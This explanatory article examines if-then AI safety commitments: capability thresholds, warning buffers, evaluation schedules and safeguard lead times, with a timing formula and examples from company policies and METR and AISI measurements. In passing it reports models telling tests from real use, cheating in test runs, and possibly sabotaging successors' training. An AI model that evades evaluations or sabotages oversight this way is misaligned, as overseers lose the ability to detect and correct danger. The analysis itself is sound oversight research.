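# Why if-then AI safety commitments depend on detecting capabilities in time

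## What is an if-then safety commitment?

In an if-then safety commitment, an AI developer names a dangerous ability that a future model might have and the protective measures that such a model would need. If a model turns out to have the ability, the developer must not continue developing or release the model until those measures are in place. Since 2023, a dozen AI companies have published policies that follow this pattern at least in part, and California's legislature and the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for AI have borrowed from them.

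In an if-then safety commitment, an AI developer promises that if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment, development or both if it needs time to put them in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, described it this way in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Without the promise to delay, the developer would only be describing its plans.

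### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make these weapons, and even fewer also want to. He worries that a capable language model could act as an expert adviser to anyone who asked, removing the protection that scarce expertise now gives. He presents this as a hypothesis. In 2024 he thought that the best models probably couldn't do this, and that tight control of supplies such as synthetic DNA might make the weapons infeasible even for people with good advice.

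The "if" in the example is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. It is the level of a dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger protection. He sets it at the point where a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent.

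The "then" consists of safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, and the example needs two. First, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from extracting such advice. This is hard because users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break the rules its developer trained it to follow. Second, the developer must protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so refusals offer little protection without secure storage. If the developer can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this would mean pausing development at the first warning signs.

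Developers make conditional promises instead of putting safeguards in place now because the safeguards are costly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that a developer needs no commitment where a quick, cheap measure would remove a risk, because it can take that measure as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible. A threshold is worth writing down when the safeguards need long preparation or even invention and the harm could be very large, which Karnofsky took to mean a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion or a nontrivial one of damage above $100 billion. Fraud fails this test because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates include help for state weapons programmes, cheap mass persuasion, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the automation of AI research itself. The dangers left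 on the list are therefore the ones for which a late discovery is hardest to repair, because nobody can build the safeguards quickly.

### Testing for the threshold

Developers test whether the "if" has been met with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do as distinct from what it usually does. The most informative test for Karnofsky's example would be to recruit able people without expertise, give one group the model and another only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group built and released a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators approximate it. They can have volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert take the model's place in a chat with novices, see where the novices need help, and later check whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert did.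 The most common method when Karnofsky wrote, and the easiest, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

A model that does badly on an exam of this sort probably cannot coach a novice through the whole task, which is harder, but a model that does well may still be far from able to do so. Easy tests therefore stop providing reassurance as models improve. Karnofsky's answer in the *Sketch* is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He argues that if a model passed, there would be no practical way left to tell whether it had crossed the threshold, and the developer should act on the strong possibility that it had.

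Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. The same model may do better with other prompts, further training or more tools, so too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A model may pass because its training data contained something close to the test, and then fail at the real task.

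Testing takes time, and developers cannot fully control how much a model improves at each step. A careful developer therefore sets a warning level below the threshold, and the distance between the two is the buffer. With a buffer, the trigger (the finding that brings the "then" into force) is evidence that a model has come near the threshold. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both included a buffer in their early policies, and Anthropic specified its size numerically.

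### A bargain between people who disagree about timing

The conditional form appealed to people who otherwise disagreed about AI risk. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that builds tests for dangerous capabilities, was already making this argument in 2023 on its public web page *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Some people wanted a moratorium on AI development, and others thought it too early to worry. Under a responsible scaling policy, development would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities that the developer could not yet handle, and otherwise continue. Both groups could support such a policy, with the first expecting it to require safeguards soon and the second expecting little more than some testing. Painter (2025) points out in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that if the sceptics are right about the dangers, the policy requires no intervention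 at all.

Painter, METR's policy director, also said that managers tend to see the teams that improve models as essential and the security and safety teams as a pleasant extra. Once a policy makes the next model depend on a safeguard, unfinished safety work could delay the product, and he has seen companies hire more people for that work as a result. This is his impression, and he advises companies on such policies, but Karnofsky cites a similar account from Anthropic of its own hiring.

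METR wrote that the scheme stops the right models "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" If tests miss a dangerous capability, sceptics of the risk get the outcome they predicted, and people worried about it get no protection. If tests keep raising false alarms, developers pay for defences against dangers that don't exist. METR called the science very new and did not promise that anyone could build tests that avoid both errors. A month after publication, it amended the page because readers feared that people would see conditional pauses as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the whole world could reliably agree on one.

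Another difficulty was that cautious developers might stop scaling while reckless ones continued. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed its rivals' continued scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### From company policy to law

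Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company highlighted its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. These documents are commonly called frontier safety policies, after the "frontier" of the most capable models. They change often. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, and the February 2026 rewrite weakened the promise to pause.

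At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the same kind of promise from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state when a risk would become intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

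Ten of the sixteen had done so by December 2025. With Magic and NVIDIA they make up the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the same month, still showed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The twelve policies also differ in how much of the if-then form they contain, by METR's count:

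| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Stated timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
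| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

All twelve policies provide for some kind of safeguards, but five express no intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. Those five companies could follow their safeguards faithfully and still not learn in time that a model needed stronger ones. Even the policies with thresholds word them loosely. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's equivalent in the version that METR compared was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Two honest evaluators could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) found that a company could score 51 percent, almost triple the median, by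 adopting every leading practice of its peers.

California has since made part of this practice mandatory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must also report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

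The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about thresholds. Companies may sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a next threshold to watch for.

Other American states are following California. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late 2026, New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027 and annual independent compliance audits start in Illinois in 2028. Congress had passed nothing comparable by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, third-party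 auditing and incident reporting, though one of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. California wants to go further, with recommendations of 18 November 2026 for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

### The "if" has to come first

Company policies and the laws that build on them assume that dangerous capabilities will be detected before anyone misuses them. In Karnofsky's example, a model gains the ability to coach a novice, testers discover this, the developer puts safeguards in place, and then somebody tries to misuse the model. The commitment protects people only if the attempted misuse comes last, and making the commitment doesn't ensure that order. A developer could test on schedule, act on every result and fully keep its commitment, and the public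 could still have access to a dangerous model because the tests had missed something.

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has a tripwire capability. Tests may not reflect what the model can do, and it may gain abilities in the years after its initial training as people find better ways to enhance it. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability, but ruling it out requires showing, with adequate confidence, that nobody could bring it out by other means.

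Painter calls the developer's side of this an inability argument, and he said in early 2025 that such arguments were getting harder to make for almost every danger on the list. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that took human professionals eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the humans did in their first two hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

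Karnofsky accepted that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough about such gaps for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He replied in 2024 that even the best models did not seem close to any proposed tripwire. That reply became much weaker in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

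## How early must a warning come for safeguards to be ready?

After a test gives a warning, the developer still has to interpret the results and get the safeguards working. The model keeps improving during that time unless the developer stops work on it. The buffer between the warning level and the capability threshold must be at least as large as that improvement, and its minimum size can be found with a short calculation.

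### The timing condition

If a single number measures the dangerous ability and grows at a steady rate, it doubles in a fixed time, D. METR's time horizon is one such number. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level, so the developer carries on and tests again only after its usual interval of I months. That second test triggers the warning. The developer then takes A months to analyse the results and reach a decision, and another S months, the safeguard lead time, to get the safeguards working. The safeguards are therefore ready I + A + S months after the first test. If the ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^((I + A + S)/D) in that time.

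The reassuring test may also have been wrong. If the testers did not bring out everything the model could do, its real ability was higher than its score by some factor g. An accurate test has a g of 1. With a g of 2, the model could already handle tasks twice as long as the test suggested. The safeguards are ready in time only if the threshold lies above the warning level by at least the ratio

R = g × 2^((I + A + S)/D)

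The table below assumes a developer that tests every three months (I = 3), needs about three weeks to decide (A = 0.75) and needs four months to build its safeguards (S = 4). These figures are illustrative, as is the 40-hour threshold in the last column, which is used only to convert each ratio into a warning level.

| Doubling time D | Lead time S | Understatement g | Required ratio R | Warning level for a 40-hour threshold |
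|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 1 | 2.2 | 19 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 | 3.8 | 10 hours |
| 89 days | 4 months | 1 | 6.3 | 6 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 | 7.7 | 5 hours |
| 4 months | none, built beforehand | 1 | 1.9 | 21 hours |

With a doubling time of four months, the warning must come when the model can do ten-hour tasks if safeguards are to be ready for forty-hour ones. Each doubling of g uses up one doubling time, so a test that finds only half of the model's ability gives this developer four months less warning. Faster growth is worse still, because halving D from four months to two squares the growth factor, from 3.8 to almost 15.

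The last row fits a developer whose safeguards are ready. It also fits one that has built none but stops development as soon as it has decided, because the model then doesn't improve while the safeguards are being built. An if-then commitment therefore depends heavily on the promise to delay, and a developer that weakens the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, needs a wider buffer to stay equally safe. However, a pause doesn't stop users from getting more out of a model that is already public, and it does nothing about rivals.

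Wide buffers are expensive. At a doubling time of four months, a ratio of 7.7 is almost a year of growth, so the developer would start paying for safeguards up to a year before it had a model that needed them. People who doubt the danger would call that a false alarm, and their criticism would have some merit if growth then slowed.

### How fast the abilities grow

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimate for the whole period hardly changed, but the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the speed-up came from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. In the worked example, using 89 days instead raises R from 4.5 to 6.3. The new tasks raised METR's estimate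 of GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, applies the same method to hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. With the other figures in the example unchanged, R rises from 2.0 to 3.1, so a company that had sized its buffer on the November estimate would have found it too small within three months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, that it could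 not yet tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. Using METR's software results at the same 80 percent level, it also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included.

Both organisations have had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). AISI set this cap so that it could compare models over time, and says the cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In longer simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. AISI's trend is useful for estimating D, but using the horizons themselves to measure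 present danger would mean working with a g above 1.

METR ran into the same problem. Since May 2026, its tracking page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set then in use. Earlier, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval contains both the ten-hour warning level and the forty-hour threshold in the second row of the table, so a developer relying on this measurement could not have told whether a warning was due or the model had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) added in March that errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans may have inflated the horizons of the best models. One approach suggested cutting them by about 30 percent, though METR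 could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60 percent one.

In November 2026 METR added tasks far longer than its old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

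AI agents seem to handle shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart suggests, but their progress does not look slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that at 80 percent success the horizon on OpenAI's real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's own numbers, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, partly support him. In October its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, far below what a benchmark horizon of 16 hours would lead one to expect. But that share had doubled from 23 percent in March, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13 to 35 percent.

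Naam may be right that messy work has a longer doubling time than tidy tests, in which case smaller buffers would be enough for dangers that involve messy work. But a developer that wrongly assumes a long doubling time will have its safeguards ready too late, while one that wrongly assumes a short doubling time will have spent money earlier than it needed to.

The formula also treats D, the doubling time, as fixed, but it seems to have changed for at least one company. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the main cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the true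 gain may be smaller. If the 1.9 figure is right and applies to a four-month doubling time, R in the example would rise from 3.8 to about 13.

### The buffers that companies set

Anthropic's September 2023 policy was the one that gave a numerical margin. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for more efficient algorithms. The company was to test again after every fourfold increase, so the margin was a little wider than the gap between tests, and training could continue during testing.

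The sixfold margin is measured in compute and R in ability, so the two can't be compared directly, but the margin can be converted into time. If a developer's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last a little over nine months, enough for the 7.75 months in the worked example. At twentyfold a year it would last about seven months, which would not be enough. Using the margin also requires measuring effective compute, which has become difficult. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Developers had been using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, to improve their models' reasoning. A company that watched only the size of its training runs would have seen little change while the best models went from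 40-minute tasks to tasks of more than two hours.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it replaced the fixed margin with its testers' informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests. A forecast can account for more kinds of improvement than a compute figure can, but outsiders can't check whether it left enough room. For automated AI research, Anthropic has since set the threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes the safeguards due by then, which would make the models harder to steal and monitor Anthropic's own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's best guess for October was a speed-up of about two on tasks that are easy to measure, with a range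 from 1.3 to 3, so any buffer is smaller than the error in the measurement.

Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds, which are test scores meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert defined this way covers the time between tests, but not necessarily the time needed to prepare safeguards. The 2024 version, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, said that if a model reached an alert threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. More precise tests can show that an alert was premature, but they don't make the safeguards ready any sooner.

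METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers that are still behind the leaders, and METR cautions that its later stages may not be adequate for the most advanced labs. The template mentions a safety margin without giving a size, but it does set timing rules. A developer tests when effective compute has grown fourfold and at least every six months, and halts development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities. With six months between tests, four weeks to confirm security, and no lead time because of the halt, the formula gives an R of about 3.3 at a doubling time of four months. Without the halt, and with four months to build safeguards, R would be 6.6.

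Another rule in the template reduces the dependence on a warning level. Before training a leading model further, a developer must write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold whose safeguards are missing. A third party must approve it. The developer therefore has to forecast the result of training instead of waiting for a score, and that forecast is the rule's weak point.

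These schemes cover the time between tests and may also cover the time needed to interpret the results. Only the promise to pause covers the time needed to build safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, and that companies should specify their safeguards in advance for the same reason. They found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause. A policy that is vague about both safeguards and pausing does not cover the time needed to build the safeguards.

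### How long safeguards take

A is the easiest of the three delays to estimate. METR says one measurement of a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. In theory the thousand or so test runs need only a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check for runs in which the model cheated. Someone then has to decide what the result means for the policy. Three weeks is a fair guess for a company in a hurry, so the four weeks in METR's template leave little slack.

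There is less evidence on S. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's standard for models that might help people make weapons, combines strong measures against misuse with security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. In a statement that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic said that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard in time. Anthropic added ASL-3 to its policy in September 2023 and first applied it to a model in May 2025. Those twenty months are an upper limit for the lead time, since nobody was working at full speed from the first day and the standard changed along the way. If the lead time really had been twenty months, and nobody had paused, the developer in the example would have needed an R of about 61. For the forty-hour threshold,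 the warning would have had to come when models could do forty-minute tasks.

Preparing safeguards in time is harder for small companies. Painter mentioned developers that have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. He had been told that to meet the security requirements, such a firm might have to pause its research and move its entire team to that work.

Defences against governments need the longest lead times. Many companies take their security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In METR's summary, level 3 protects against most malicious actors and insiders, level 4 against the standard operations of the leading cyber organisations, and level 5 against their top-priority operations. Under METR's template, a developer would need protection against top-priority state operations before it even builds a model that can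 automate AI research. According to Painter, people disagree on whether anyone can keep a determined state out, or for how long. If nobody can, S is infinite and no buffer is wide enough. A developer that took its commitment literally would then have to stay below the threshold indefinitely.

Security also has to be ready earlier than misuse filters. Filters only matter once people can use the model, so a developer can delay the release and finish them after training. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, which is a good reason for the template's rule that security must be in place before a model reaches the threshold.

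### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes steady growth, but a single new model can cover several doublings at once, and an improved version of an existing model can also bring a jump. After AISI had tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) that completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the attack before. A buffer based on the average trend should therefore include a factor for the largest jump its designers think plausible, though there have been too few measurements for past jumps to be a good guide.

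The formula also treats capability as a single quantity, but it varies by type of task. METR (2026) notes in its January summary of the measure's limits that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software and research tasks. The widest buffer in the table is less than a fifth of that gap. The November update found another kind of unevenness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them most easily on those tasks. So a warning based on coding tasks may come much too early for a danger that depends on judgment, or too late for one that depends on a skill nobody thought to track.

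Researchers have long disagreed about whether abilities grow smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a warning level is useless, because a model just below the threshold scores the same as one far below it.

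Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Marking a sum as right or wrong gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right. With partial credit for the same sums, the improvement was smooth and predictable.

A model can improve gradually at each step of an attack and still jump in its ability to complete the whole attack. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. Suppose the steps are equally hard and success on one doesn't affect the next. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete the attack about 3 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would complete it about 52 percent of the time. The harm depends on the whole attack, so the jump is real for the victims. The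 developer can still see it coming by tracking success on individual steps, and AISI publishes the average number of steps completed as well as the number of finished attacks. This only works where someone has already broken the danger down into steps and can test each one safely.

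## Can a dangerous capability arrive between evaluations?

A dangerous capability can arrive between evaluations because developers test a model at intervals and keep improving it in the meantime. A developer starts a new round of tests when effective compute has grown by a set factor, when a set time has passed, or when it is about to release a model, so the interval may not be the fixed number of months used in the timing condition. Under any of these rules, a model can have abilities for weeks or months that its last test did not measure.

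### The schedules in the policies

Most of the rules in the table below come from policies that METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison. The twofold step in OpenAI's first version comes from *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Policy | What starts a new round of tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months |
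| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold growth in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain |
| Microsoft | During and after the main training run, before deployment, and at least every six months |
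| OpenAI, 2025 | A planned deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The first external release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities |

If a developer's effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would double in under four months, quadruple in about seven and grow sixfold in about nine. At that pace, a developer would have reached the time limits in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind rules before the compute limits. Of the compute rules, only OpenAI's, which was triggered by a doubling, would have required tests about as often as a three-month schedule.

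Evaluating at smaller increases in compute also leaves less room for a sudden jump. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. The risk could therefore change within a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's fourfold interval between evaluations unsafe and OpenAI's twofold interval wiser. In-context learning is a basic ability, not a dangerous one, so the example shows that jumps of this size can happen but not how often they happen in hacking or biology.

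Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, as defined by the fourfold and six-month limits. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided otherwise. Microsoft, Meta and G42 also use a simpler round of tests to decide whether to run a more thorough one. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. If those evaluators were wrong, G42 repeats their mistake without running a full test of its own.

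By 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had moved from evaluating models at fixed steps in compute to evaluating them after certain events. OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model that it plans to release, and agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. During development, it selects a version of the model to assess only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind looks for meaningful new capabilities with automated benchmarks, which it may run whenever a stage of training ends. Events fit the way companies now develop models better than a multiple of compute does, but the developer must judge whether an event has occurred. An outsider who knew a company's compute could have checked whether it had missed a fourfold step, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a gain was "meaningful".

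Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite sets a schedule for reports instead of tests. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, plus any internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Readers can therefore no longer predict from the policy which result will trigger which safeguard, though the first Risk Reports may contain better reasoning than the old test results did.

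### When Anthropic tested late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and acknowledged that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It had used the extra days to improve its elicitation, which it thought made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

Extending the interval between evaluations by three days matters very little, but doubling it matters a good deal. In the worked example, where the doubling time is four months, moving from three months to six raises the required ratio from 3.8 to 6.4. A more careful test can make up for this if it brings out about 1.7 times as much of the model's ability as the rushed one. Anthropic did not claim a gain of that size. It thought there was little risk that its tests had badly understated the model's abilities,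 although the same review found that some of them had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The review also found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy promised. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict capabilities with confidence. It judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, and warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. The company deserves credit for publishing these findings. They also show that a testing schedule can fail without outsiders noticing, since outsiders checking the dates could have spotted only the late tests.

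### Why compute is a poor clock

A compute step is a good way to time evaluations if a model improves mainly because its developer uses more computation to train it. Naver says it uses one because AI systems usually perform better as they get bigger. That described pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, fairly well. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because a developer can apply reinforcement learning to a finished model and greatly improve its ability to use tools or work through long tasks.

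Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. If the developer increases reinforcement learning tenfold, to 100 units, total compute rises from 110 units to 200, or about 1.8 times. That wouldn't trigger a rule that calls for new tests after a fourfold increase in total compute, even though reinforcement learning now brings many of the gains in capability.

Effective compute is meant to correct for this. But to calculate it, the developer must know how much computation would have produced the same improvement, which requires having already measured the improvement. In its 2024 rule, Anthropic measured fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar months because, it conceded, it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

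Calendar time is a better guide to these gains than compute, but relying on it means assuming that each month brings about as much progress as the last. If Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times, as its own index suggests, six months now bring as much progress as eleven did before. A six-month rule written in 2024 would then allow almost twice as much progress as intended.

The EU code of practice allows for more kinds of change. Its signatories choose "trigger points" for light evaluations, based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses when it answers, or affordances, meaning the tools and systems a model can reach. A signatory could test a model again when it gains internet access, even without further training. But the code offers these as examples, and a signatory that chose only training compute could miss such a change.

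OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such a check would come at the right time, before the training that might produce a dangerous capability. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something it is working towards, so this is not yet a rule it follows in every case.

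### Before release

A rule that requires tests before release doesn't address the risks a model poses before the public can use it. During that time, the developer trains and tests the model and often uses it internally. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could do damage through the tools it can use.

Companies have particular reasons to worry about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets a threshold for AI systems capable of sabotage serious enough to make a later catastrophe more likely. In the near future, the company expects this threshold to matter most for systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such systems could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. These internal models may also be far more capable than public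 ones. Business Standard, citing Axios, reported in November 2026 that some are said to be, but the claim rests on unnamed sources and can't establish how wide the gap is.

Testing carries its own risk, because testers remove a model's restraints to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. In the policies that METR quotes, Anthropic commits to testing models without safety training that could hide their abilities, and OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the best tools available. The copy under test may therefore be the least restrained version of the model. If the test concerns hacking, the developer has to contain that copy before knowing how well it can hack.

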